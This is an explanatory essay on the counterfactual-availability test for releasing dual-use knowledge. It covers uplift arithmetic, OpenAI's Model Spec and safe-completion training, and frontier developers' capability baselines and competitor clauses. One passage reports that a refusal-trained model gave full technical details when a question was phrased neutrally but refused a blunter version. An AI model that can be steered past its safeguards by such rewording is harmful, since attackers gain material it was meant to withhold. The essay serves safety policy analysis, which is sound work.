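# Counterfactual Availability as the Test for Releasing Dual-Use Knowledge

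## What the test asks and where model policies use it

Counterfactual availability is a test for deciding whether to share knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. A person applying it considers whether the asker could have got the same information about as easily without this answer, leaving aside for the moment how alarming the information sounds. Withholding the answer achieves little if they could have, but if they couldn't, the answer may be what makes the harm possible. Journal editors and security researchers have long used this reasoning to decide what to publish, and AI developers now use it to decide what their models may tell the public.

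Someone might ask an AI system how a buffer overflow works, or where to find an undiscovered flaw in the software that hospitals run. A buffer overflow is a common programming mistake that lets an intruder write into parts of a computer's memory that should be closed to them. Any computer security textbook explains it, so a would-be intruder could look it up if the model refused to answer. No textbook, website or expert could supply the hospital flaw, so a refusal would leave the intruder with nothing, or at least with months of searching ahead. A developer who applies the test therefore lets the model explain buffer overflows but treats the request for the flaw with great caution, even though a hospital's own engineers would have excellent reasons to ask both questions.

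Dual-use knowledge serves both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. The usual term for the danger, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2011 paper *Information Hazards* defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the prospect of spreading it, where the information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper also sorts these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can do harm even without specifics. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already known, so that people who had overlooked it take it up. Attention hazards are a problem for the counterfactual availability test because drawing attention to information can do harm even when the information was already public.

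### The comparison

Let p₁ be the chance of a given harm if the model answers, p₀ the chance if it does not, S the severity of the harm and B the benefit of answering. The developer should share the answer when

(p₁ − p₀) × S < B.

The difference p₁ − p₀, called the uplift, is how much having the answer increases an actor's chance of causing the harm. Estimating p₀ requires a baseline, which is an assumption about the tools, information, skill, time and money the actor has without the answer. A developer who imagines a trained scientist with a year to spare will get a different p₀ from one who imagines a teenager with a search engine, and may reach a different decision about releasing the same text.

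Availability affects the uplift through p₀. Suppose for simplicity that the harm is impossible without the information. Let q be the chance that the attacker finds it elsewhere, and c the chance that an attacker who has it succeeds. Then p₁ = c and p₀ = q × c, so the uplift is c × (1 − q). As q approaches 1, the uplift approaches 0, however large c is.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a million people ask a model each kind of question, ten of them mean harm, and an attacker who has the information succeeds one time in a hundred. If 98 per cent of attackers would find the textbook explanation anyway, answering adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to each attacker's chance of success, or 0.002 expected successful attacks across all ten. For the undiscovered flaw, q is zero, so answering adds 0.1 expected successful attacks, fifty times as many. The other 999,990 people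 benefit from the answer in both cases.

That result can change with the severity of the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is a stolen password, 0.002 extra attacks is a small harm compared with the benefit of helping a million people. If it is an epidemic with a million deaths, the same 0.002 comes to 2,000 expected deaths, and high availability is no longer enough to justify release. This is probably part of why developers write flat prohibitions for weapons of mass destruction and softer rules elsewhere.

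The simple version also ignores that a model can often help an attacker more than a library can. A model can pick the relevant page out of thousands, explain it at the reader's level and correct the reader's mistakes afterwards. If c₁ is the attacker's chance of success with the model's answer and c₀ is the chance with whatever the attacker would have found otherwise, the uplift becomes c₁ − q × c₀. Even at q = 1, an uplift of c₁ − c₀ remains. So a developer has to watch both how easily people could find the information and how usable the model makes it.

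The practical case for the test is that refusing public information mostly affects people nobody meant to stop. Nurses, novelists and network engineers ask about poisons and break-ins for ordinary reasons, and they vastly outnumber attackers. A student could look the information up as easily as a criminal could, but someone planning a crime will spend an evening on it, while a student who meets a refusal may drop the question or settle for a worse source. So q tends to be higher for the attacker than for the honest asker. Most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, and a developer who refuses everything remotely related blocks a great deal of legitimate teaching and research.

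All of this assumes that most answers already exist somewhere. That would not hold for a superintelligent answerer (often called an oracle), a question-answering system that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. People would consult it mainly for what nobody yet knows. For those answers, q is near zero whether the subject is a cure or a weapon, so we cannot distinguish the two by availability alone.

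### How OpenAI's rule changed

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. The first version, from May 2024, included a rule against providing information hazards, with an availability clause under which the model should lean towards a helpful answer if an ordinary web search would easily turn up the information. In the notation above, a high q counted in favour of answering. The clause made the counterfactual reasoning explicit, but it was crude because the model usually had to guess what a search would return.

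The clause was gone by October 2025. Under the information-hazard rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model must not give detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit, could harm people or property, or could lead to large-scale harm. The ban covers any steps towards creating, obtaining, magnifying or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The rule has "root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so neither users nor companies building on the model can switch it off. OpenAI also explicitly rules out exceptions for informational or historical purposes. The only leeway is for certain transformations, such as translation, of restricted text that the user supplies. Whatever OpenAI's motive, this fits the counterfactual reasoning fairly well, because a user who pastes in a text already has it.

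For dual-use topics, the model should reply with neutral facts and leave out step-by-step instructions, calculations and strategic insights that could increase the risk. In OpenAI's example about an illegal drug, the model may describe the drug in general terms and explain its dangers and legal status, but it may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even to a historian. In the pathogen examples, the model confirms in one sentence that US regulations list a certain virus as a dangerous agent, but refuses to explain how to turn a tiny sample of a pathogen into a usable quantity.

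That rule does not depend on whether the recipe is already in print. In the privacy rule of the same document, OpenAI goes further and explicitly rejects availability as a reason to release information. The model must not give out private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". In one example, a user wants home addresses, social security numbers and credit card details for everyone at a firm, and the model must decline even if those details have leaked. This is consistent with the counterfactual test if the test considers how hard the information is to get. A leaked number somewhere on the internet is much harder to get than the same number in a table beside its owner's name, and collecting such details is a large part of an identity thief's work.

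OpenAI accepts that some information its model gives can be misused. The model should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, even though a thief could use the same list. OpenAI concedes that this is not ideal, but argues that withholding all knowledge with a conceivable bad use would be impractical. It relies on its usage policies, which let it act against users' accounts, to deal with the remaining misuse.

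The strict classification predates October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, found information hazards among the restricted content in the February 2025 version. OpenAI rewrote the document again on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new wording and found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The red-line principles, which rule out help with weapons of mass destruction, had not changed.

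Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes revisions concerning context, oversight, agency, some default behaviours and style, and gives no sign of a return to the 2024 clause. In its summary, however, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This suggests a counterfactual comparison, because the consequence of an answer is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it.

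OpenAI has explained its Model Spec revisions in general terms, without giving a specific reason for removing the availability clause. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presents the February 2025 rewrite as a commitment to intellectual freedom with guardrails against real harm. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the 2026 version, OpenAI explains the update by saying that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions do not address. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the usual causes of a revision: public feedback, problems that staff notice, changes in safety policy, and new capabilities or products. Any of these could have led to the removal of the clause.

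So the reason has to be inferred. One possible reason comes from the same post, where OpenAI defends specific rules by arguing that a model sees only the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation, how an answer will later be used, or what safeguards exist outside the model. With so little information, a model is bad at judging how easily a particular user could find something elsewhere. Perhaps a likelier reason is a change in training that OpenAI had announced two months earlier.

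### Limiting the detail instead of refusing

Refusal training, the older method, taught a model to comply fully with requests that looked benign and decline those that looked malicious. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI put the same technical question to o3, a reasoning model trained this way, in a neutral phrasing and then in a slightly blunter one. o3 gave full working details in reply to the neutral version but flatly refused the blunter one. Refusal training is therefore close to useless for limiting uplift, since an attacker can always choose the neutral phrasing.

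Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the model's answer and gives much less weight to the user's apparent intent. In the first of its two stages, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. To produce them, a reasoning model receives each prompt with the written safety policy for the prompt's category, then generates a chain of reasoning and an answer. Another model discards the unsafe examples. The model in training then receives the prompt without the policy and learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. It learns to give three kinds of reply: a direct answer where there is no material risk, a high-level answer without operational detail where the policy restricts the content, and a polite refusal with alternatives where no part of the request can be met safely.

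In the reinforcement-learning stage the model tries out answers and receives scores for them. One scoring model gives a safety score s between 0 and 1 for how well the answer keeps to the policy, with lower scores for worse violations. Another gives a helpfulness score h, also between 0 and 1, which credits indirect help such as a clear explanation or a lawful alternative. The reward is the product,

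r = h × s.

As an example with made-up values, a thorough but dangerous answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0 gets a reward of 0 because OpenAI multiplies the two scores. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1. An overview that omits the dangerous steps, with h = 0.6 and s = 1, gets 0.6, so training pushes the model towards the overview. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the dangerous answer would still have received 0.9 for its helpfulness.

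OpenAI changed its policy on illicit wrongdoing at the same time. The deciding factor had been whether a prompt sought advice or instructions. It became whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, which Yuan and colleagues call "meaningful facilitation". Procedural guidance, troubleshooting, disclosing sensitive data and supplying ideas all count towards it. Whether a response lowers a barrier depends on how high the barrier would be without it, so the test still requires a comparison with a baseline, even though the public rule no longer mentions availability. One of the policy's examples also includes an availability condition, since it lets the model answer a question about car thieves' most effective strategies with a broad overview of commonly known methods.

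Under the policy, the model must decline if a user announces an intention to do harm, even when the information is general, otherwise permissible, and available anywhere. This is consistent with the formula because B is zero or negative for a declared attacker, so any uplift outweighs it.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini and differed from each other only in safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in many other ways too, so the controlled pair is better evidence about the method. The researchers used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each, and an AI grader scored the answers. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. Counting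 only safe answers, its helpfulness on malicious prompts was more than one point higher on a four-point scale, because it offered cautions and alternatives instead of a bare refusal. It did slightly worse than the other model on malicious prompts about illicit activity, but the researchers think this regression consists mostly of milder failures. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones.

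On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The production models differed more in severity. Among answers the grader had marked unsafe, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's carried moderate or high potential for harm, against 42.7 per cent of o3's. Human reviewers, who never saw OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87 per cent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and the refusal-trained one in 30 per cent.

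These are good results for a method of writing safer answers, but none of the figures measures uplift. The graders judged whether an answer broke the policy or how much harm it might enable. Nobody compared what a person could do with the answer to what the same person could do with a search engine. The reward has no term for availability either, because the scoring models work from the prompt and the final answer. An answer would probably lose about as many marks for a detail found in every library as for an equally actionable one that nobody has ever written down.

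A limit on detail makes a model somewhat less useful to honest users when the material is already in textbooks. It helps with new material because it still applies when there are no published sources to compare with. This protection is only partial, because when the idea itself is dangerous, which Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a model can leave out every step and still reveal the dangerous part.

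### One answer and a whole model

The rules so far govern single replies. Developers also set capability thresholds for a whole model, at which they add safeguards or hold back a release, and they measure these against baselines of their own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers risks from frontier capabilities and the safeguards those risks require, while its separate Model Spec covers how a model should behave across a wide range of situations.

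The formula applies to both single replies and whole models, but p₁ is the chance of harm given one text in the first case and given months of access in the second. Those months can include thousands of questions and corrections, and perhaps work that the model carries out itself. A thousand answers can each add almost nothing to what a library offers and still, together, take a novice further than the library would, because each one fits the problem the novice has just run into. A check on single answers would pass all of them. A check on the model can also miss a harmful reply, since a model far below any threshold for catastrophic capability can still give out a stranger's home address.

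The available evidence also differs. Before a release, a company has weeks for testing and can compare how volunteers perform on a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with and without the model's help. During a conversation, the model has a few seconds and can only estimate, from memory or a quick search, what the user would have found alone.

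## Choosing what to compare the answer against

The uplift depends on p₀, the chance of the harm without the answer, so the developer's choice of baseline largely determines the verdict. To set the baseline, the developer has to choose a date, decide which tools count, and specify the actor's skill, time and money.

### Date, tools, skill and resources

The baseline's date matters because public tools keep improving. In 2021 people had search engines, scientific papers and online forums, but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. By the end of 2023 they could also ask several capable chatbots technical questions. A baseline set today could include every model now on the market.

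Even an up-to-date baseline can leave out a whole class of tools, so developers also have to decide which tools to count. Few people would leave out libraries and search engines. There is also a strong case for including open-weight models, because anyone can download a model's trained parameters, run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Rival companies' assistants are harder to classify. The rival may refuse dangerous questions, close an attacker's account or tighten its safeguards next month, so its assistant belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get it to answer. A developer who counts every capable assistant as freely available will overestimate p₀ and so underestimate the uplift.

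The actor's skill can change the result even when the tools stay the same. Suppose an answer raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1 to 1 per cent and an expert's from 30 to 33 per cent. The novice's chance grows tenfold and the expert's by a tenth, but the expert gains more percentage points, 3 compared with 0.9. Which group matters more depends on how many people are in each. With a thousand ill-meaning novices and ten ill-meaning experts, answering adds about 9 successful attacks among the novices and 0.3 among the experts.

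Numbers like these are probably why developers start with novices. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that members all agree only on measuring uplift for low-skilled actors who try to develop biological weapons. Several members also look for signs that a model helps people with doctorates, who might use that help to make something new.

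Assuming that an actor has more time and money can raise or lower the uplift. An actor with unlimited time can read the whole public literature, which brings p₀ close to p₁. An actor without a laboratory may fail even with the answer, so the uplift is also close to zero. The uplift is largest for someone who has everything the attack requires except what the answer supplies. Anthropic's former baseline was close to this case. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic assumed attackers with funding and up to a year to spend, but no specialised expertise at the start.

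### One answer, four baselines

An invented case shows how much these choices can matter. An actor with a given skill, budget and time has a 12 per cent chance of causing some harm if a model answers a question. Without the answer, the chance is 2 per cent with 2021 tools, 3 per cent with 2023 tools, 8 per cent with today's open-weight models and 11 per cent with today's assistants.

Under the formula from the previous section, the developer should share the answer when the uplift is smaller than B/S, the benefit divided by the severity of the harm. Suppose the benefit is a twentieth of the severity, so the limit is 5 percentage points.

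| Baseline | Chance without the answer | Uplift as a difference | Uplift as a ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 10 points | 6.0 | Withhold |
| Tools of 2023 | 3% | 9 points | 4.0 | Withhold |
| Today's open-weight models | 8% | 4 points | 1.5 | Share |
| Today's assistants | 11% | 1 point | 1.09 | Share |

The verdict changes between the second and third rows, although the answer, the actor and the harm are the same in every row. It would change at the same point for a developer who used ratios and withheld any answer that at least doubled the risk.

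Of the 10 points in the top row, tools that appeared between 2021 and 2023 added 1, open-weight models 5, commercial assistants 3 and the answer itself 1. A developer who compares the answer with what was available in 2021 attributes all 10 points to it, although 9 came from other people's products. If the developer compares it with today's assistants instead, only 1 point is attributed to the answer, and nobody has to account for the other 9. The 10-point figure is a good description of how much the danger has grown since 2021, but the 1-point figure is a better guide to what withholding this answer would achieve.

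The formula uses the difference because expected harm grows in proportion to it. Ratios are useful when nobody knows the absolute chances, which is common with rare catastrophes, but they can mislead. A sixfold increase from one in ten million still leaves a very small chance, while an increase from 50 to 60 per cent is a much larger difference but a ratio of only 1.2.

### What developers chose

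OpenAI has kept 2021 as its baseline for biological and chemical risk. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help towards known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, uses the same 2021 comparison for the middle of its three tiers for these weapons. For the lowest tier, OpenAI compares the model with public information and search engines. To judge how far a model speeds up OpenAI's own research, however, the company uses what its researchers could do in 2024 as the baseline.

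Anthropic used to compare full access to its model with the online resources of 2023. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses 2023 as a baseline only in a footnote to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns work for which a well-funded team would "otherwise" have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so the year is no longer a fixed baseline. The threshold for known weapons is significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, and it has no baseline year.

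Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI instead of a baseline year. Its misuse thresholds concern additional expected harm, and a footnote explains that "additional" means relative to that baseline. Google compares its model with other companies' public models only later, when it decides whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable.

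Meta also leaves AI out of the comparison, but at an earlier stage. The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers only outcomes that meet four conditions, one of which is that they are "net new". An outcome is net new if it could not be brought about at the same scale, by the same actor or at the same cost using existing tools without general-purpose AI. OpenAI has a nearly identical condition and credits Meta's earlier framework as an influence. Meta uses this condition to select which harms to consider, not to measure any particular model.

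Meta may run uplift studies, and it defines their control group as people with textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". In the invented case, Meta could include the harm because few people could cause it before AI, yet find an uplift of 1 point when it runs a study against today's assistants. This definition of the control group may explain why the Frontier Model Forum, in a 2025 survey of its members' frameworks, described Meta's baseline as including other frontier models, which does not fit Meta's current definition of net new.

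Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has assessors consider the marginal uplift a model provides over currently available tools and information, including open-weight models. The risk level depends on how much the model helps, how skilled the user is, and whether the weapon is already known. A model is high risk if it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel weapon, or to someone with a general scientific education working on a known one. A model that gives some assistance to an expert working on a known weapon is medium risk. A model that merely repeats public information about such weapons is low risk, which is a nearly direct application of the counterfactual availability test.

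Amazon's wording was similar when the Frontier Model Forum collected its members' thresholds in May 2025. Its threshold was material uplift, beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide, that would let a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

The stage at which a developer considers AI tools already on the market matters as much as the choice of year. OpenAI and Google set their thresholds against a world without today's AI, and consider rivals when they decide which safeguards are enough. In the invented case, they would record about 10 points, conclude that the model had crossed a threshold, and then debate safeguards. Microsoft considers currently available tools while scoring the model, before any safeguards, and Amazon built them into its threshold. Microsoft and Amazon might record between 1 and 4 points and therefore never debate safeguards.

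None of these developers gives a number for how much uplift is too much. Their thresholds describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must use their own judgement about what those words mean. Two companies with the same baseline and the same test results could therefore reach different decisions.

### "Uniquely enable" and "substantially contribute"

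Meta has changed how strong a link it requires between a model and a harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes Meta's earlier wording, which defined thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario. In April 2026, Meta made "substantially contribute" its main standard. A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a material factor in it, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is "an essential controlling factor".

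"Uniquely enable" could mean at least two things. It could mean that nobody could carry out the attack without AI, or that nobody could carry it out without this particular model. Taken literally, the first meaning would make the invented answer count as safe, because 2 per cent of attackers would have succeeded with the tools of 2021. The second would let a developer justify releasing almost any model by pointing to a rival's model of similar ability. Under this meaning, if two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, neither model would uniquely enable anything. The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts have often asked whether each fire was a substantial factor in the damage, and Meta's new wording is close to that test.

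"Substantially contribute" avoids the absurd result with two identical models, but Meta still needs a baseline to apply it. One measure of the contribution is the share of successful attacks that would have failed without the answer, (p₁ − p₀)/p₁. That share is 10/12 (83 per cent) against the tools of 2021, which most people would call a material factor, and 1/12 (8 per cent) against today's assistants, which is at least debatable. Meta does not give a share at which a contribution becomes material.

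Meta still uses the older standard as one of its tests. A model reaches the "critical" level if releasing it could uniquely enable an attack scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. It is also "critical" if continued development alone could substantially contribute to such a scenario. If release could do this but continued development alone could not, the level is "high".

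The new standard is stricter on paper, because a model can be a material factor without being essential. But Meta softened the consequences in the same revision. The response to a critical rating changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and the response to a high rating from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". More models should reach these levels under the new rules, but they can go ahead once Meta has validated safeguards that bring the risk back down.

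### Fixed or moving

The argument for a fixed baseline is that public tools improve every year. A new model compared with current tools may therefore always seem to add little, even as the total help available to an attacker keeps growing. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost" and warns that it could hide dangerous increases in absolute capability that society should respond to.

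The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for the growth in danger that can result. Suppose some catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and developers release ten models, each of which raises the chance by 10 per cent. Each developer compares its model with the world just before the release, finds an increase of 10 per cent, and stays below a limit of, say, 20 per cent. After ten releases the chance has grown by a factor of

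1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6,

so it is now about 2.6 per cent, and nobody has broken a rule. With the original world as a fixed baseline, the same limit would have stopped the second release, because 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

That calculation assumes every release adds something the earlier ones lacked. If ten companies release models that offer the same help, an attacker needs only one of them, and the risk rises by 10 per cent in total. Risk creep therefore depends more on successive improvements than on the number of models. This limits the argument, but it may not be very reassuring, since each generation of models tends to be more capable than the last.

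A developer could produce risk creep even on its own, by comparing each new model with its previous one. OpenAI and Google partly prevent this. OpenAI reviews other companies' deployments when it considers the risk already in the world, and Google gives a non-Google model as its example of a comparable model. But two companies could still produce risk creep together, because each can release a slightly stronger model that then becomes part of the other's baseline.

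But a fixed baseline can restrain careful developers while everyone else releases the answer anyway. In the invented case, a developer who compares with 2021 withholds the answer because it gives a 10-point uplift. The attacker then turns to another assistant and still has an 11 per cent chance. Withholding the answer lowers the attacker's chance by only 1 point and denies the answer to every honest user. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers may be unable to keep to such a standard without common rules for the industry.

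The threat also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. Hospitals patch their software, and governments stockpile vaccines. A developer who compares an attacker's success rate in 2021 with one measured today will mix up the effect of the answer with the effect of changes in defences. A better baseline is an imagined attacker who has the tools of 2021 but faces today's defences. This removes one objection to fixed baselines, although the imagined attacker becomes less realistic every year.

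Marginal risk became prominent in AI policy during the dispute over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics should show how much risk such models add to that from existing technology. They found that research at the time was insufficient to determine this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Asking for this comparison was useful because some warnings about open models did not mention search engines. The same reasoning is less reassuring when the existing technology consists mostly of other recent AI models.

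The two kinds of baseline are probably best used together. A fixed baseline lets a developer track the total risk added by AI, and a moving one lets it estimate how much its own restraint would achieve. OpenAI and Google do roughly this when they set thresholds against a baseline without today's AI and take rivals into account later. The weakness is that the comparison with rivals can lead a company to dismiss a warning based on the fixed baseline. If every company finds that its own share is small, the total risk will have grown and none will have a reason to stop. A government could still act on the total, or the companies could agree on common limits.

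### When a rival releases first

Some developers have said in advance what they will do if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise overall risk and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

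The last condition would stop a race between two companies that both accepted it. The company with weaker safeguards could not relax them at all, and the other could relax its own only until they were slightly stronger than the first company's. But a company that has made no such promise can still lower its safeguards, and the others may then follow most of the way down, provided that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. No agreed scale exists for ranking safeguards, so outsiders may also find it hard to check whose are "more protective".

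OpenAI can take rivals into account without invoking this clause or meeting the three conditions. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, considers the risk from other companies' deployments whenever it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient.

Google DeepMind considers a rival's release alongside the strength of its own safeguards, the scale of its own release and the record of past misuse. If another company's public model has reached the same threshold and has less effective safeguards, Google DeepMind regards its own release as less likely to add materially to the risk. Unlike OpenAI, it does not require itself to announce the adjustment or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

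Google has also loosened its rule for protecting model weights against theft. An earlier version, quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, allowed lower security for a model no more capable than widely available models, provided those models had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In the current version, Google DeepMind gives the example of a model no more capable than public ones with weaker security, and no longer mentions whether the public models have caused harm. A thief gains little by stealing what is already available, but under the older wording, Google could not have used this exception once the available models had demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

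Anthropic's former clause applied earlier than OpenAI's. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, Anthropic could reconsider its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to keep more conservative safeguards than that developer and press for regulation.

The words "about to" matter because they let two companies each justify a release by expecting the other's. Suppose each has a model that would raise an attacker's chance of success from 8 to 12 per cent, and the models offer the same help, so a second release adds nothing to the first. If both companies hold back, the chance stays at 8 per cent. But if each expects the other to release, each calculates that its own release would add no risk. Both then release, which makes both predictions correct and raises the chance to 12 per cent.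 A company that waits for a confirmed release, as OpenAI promises to, can't make this mistake on the basis of an expectation alone.

Anthropic's current policy has no such clause and has little need for one, because Anthropic no longer promises to bring its models' absolute risk down to an acceptable level regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened when it changed the policy.

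Anthropic has replaced the old clause with rules about how it may use the argument from marginal risk. They apply when Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and defends going ahead partly by arguing that other systems pose much of that risk anyway. In its regular risk reports, it must then compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, as well as by the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

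Anthropic has also committed to stricter precautions in two situations that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field in highly capable models, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models can make such a case, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information about competitors that both commitments require.

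Anthropic's rules allow more than its old promise did, since a company can follow all of them and still release a model it considers dangerous in absolute terms. Their main advantage is that Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to what competitors already offer. A similar report on the invented case would give both the 10 points and the 1 point.

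## Checking whether the information is already available

Once a baseline has set the actor's tools and skills, the developer has to find out whether someone with them could reach this particular answer. Information is "stated" if somebody has already published it. It is "derivable" if nobody has, but a skilled person could work it out from public sources within a set effort, such as a month of full-time work. It is "new" if even that person could not. The chance q that an attacker would find the information elsewhere is usually high for stated information and close to zero for new information. For derivable information, q depends heavily on who the attacker is.

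### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer usually mixes all three kinds, so the check begins by splitting it into separate claims. Suppose someone asks a model how a burglar could silence a certain make of office alarm, and the model drafts an answer with ten claims. A reviewer searches for each one. Seven are in the installer's manual, and two are in a pair of conference talks that each describe some of the alarm's faults. The tenth claim is that only one of these faults can still be exploited in the current version, and the reviewer can't find that claim anywhere.

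The reviewer next looks for a single source that contains the whole answer. No source here does, because the manual leaves out the faults and neither talk covers the current version. If one web page contained all ten claims, the answer would count as stated, and the reviewer would only have to consider how hard the page is to find and how much more usable the model's version is.

The last step is to estimate whether a skilled person could work out what is missing, and how much work it would take. An alarm engineer who had seen both talks could buy a unit and try each fault in an afternoon, but a burglar who has never opened an alarm might not be able to derive the answer. A verdict of "derivable" is therefore of little use unless the reviewer also records who could derive the answer and with how much work.

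Looking for a single source may seem fussy when every claim is easy to find, but the arithmetic is in its favour. Suppose an attacker needs ten pieces of information and has a 90 per cent chance of finding each. A reviewer who considers them one at a time will conclude that all ten are more or less public. If the searches succeed or fail independently, however, the chance of finding all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

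so an answer that collects them raises the attacker's chance of having everything from 35 per cent to 100. People who find one piece are often good at finding the others, so the true starting figure is probably somewhere between 35 and 90 per cent.

Reviewers can also find the information more easily than attackers can, because they have read the answer and can search for its exact terms, while an attacker starts with only the question. A fairer check would give a second person only the question, along with the tools and time an attacker is assumed to have, and see what they find. This is far too slow to do for every conversation, but a developer could do it before release for a sample of answers on each sensitive topic.

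### How patent examiners do it

Patent examiners routinely make a similar check, since an inventor can't patent what the public already has. They compare the invention with existing public material, called the prior art, in two ways.

In US patent law, an earlier source "anticipates" an invention if that source alone describes every element of the invention and is enabling. *Enablement Standard for Anticipatory Prior Art*, a chapter of a US patent treatise, explains that an enabling source has enough detail for a person of ordinary skill to make the invention without undue experimentation. For example, an earlier paper that only prints the formula of a chemical compound does not anticipate a later patent claim to that compound unless a skilled chemist could work out how to make it.

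Anticipation is close to what "stated" means here, and developers should borrow its enabling condition. Without it, a reviewer who finds the name or formula of something dangerous in a textbook could wrongly conclude that the method is public too. Patent examiners also presume that an earlier source works unless the applicant shows otherwise, according to the US patent office's *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* (2024). But a developer who presumed that every set of instructions on the internet worked would overestimate q, because some are wrong.

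An invention can be too obvious to patent even if no single source discloses all of it. The USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024) follow the Supreme Court's 1966 decision in *Graham v. John Deere*. The examiner establishes what the prior art contains, how the invention differs from it, and what level of skill is ordinary in the field, then decides whether the invention would have been obvious to a person of that skill before the application's filing date. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court described this person as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", who can often fit several patents together like pieces of a puzzle. A combination of familiar elements is likely to be obvious if it uses known methods and yields predictable results.

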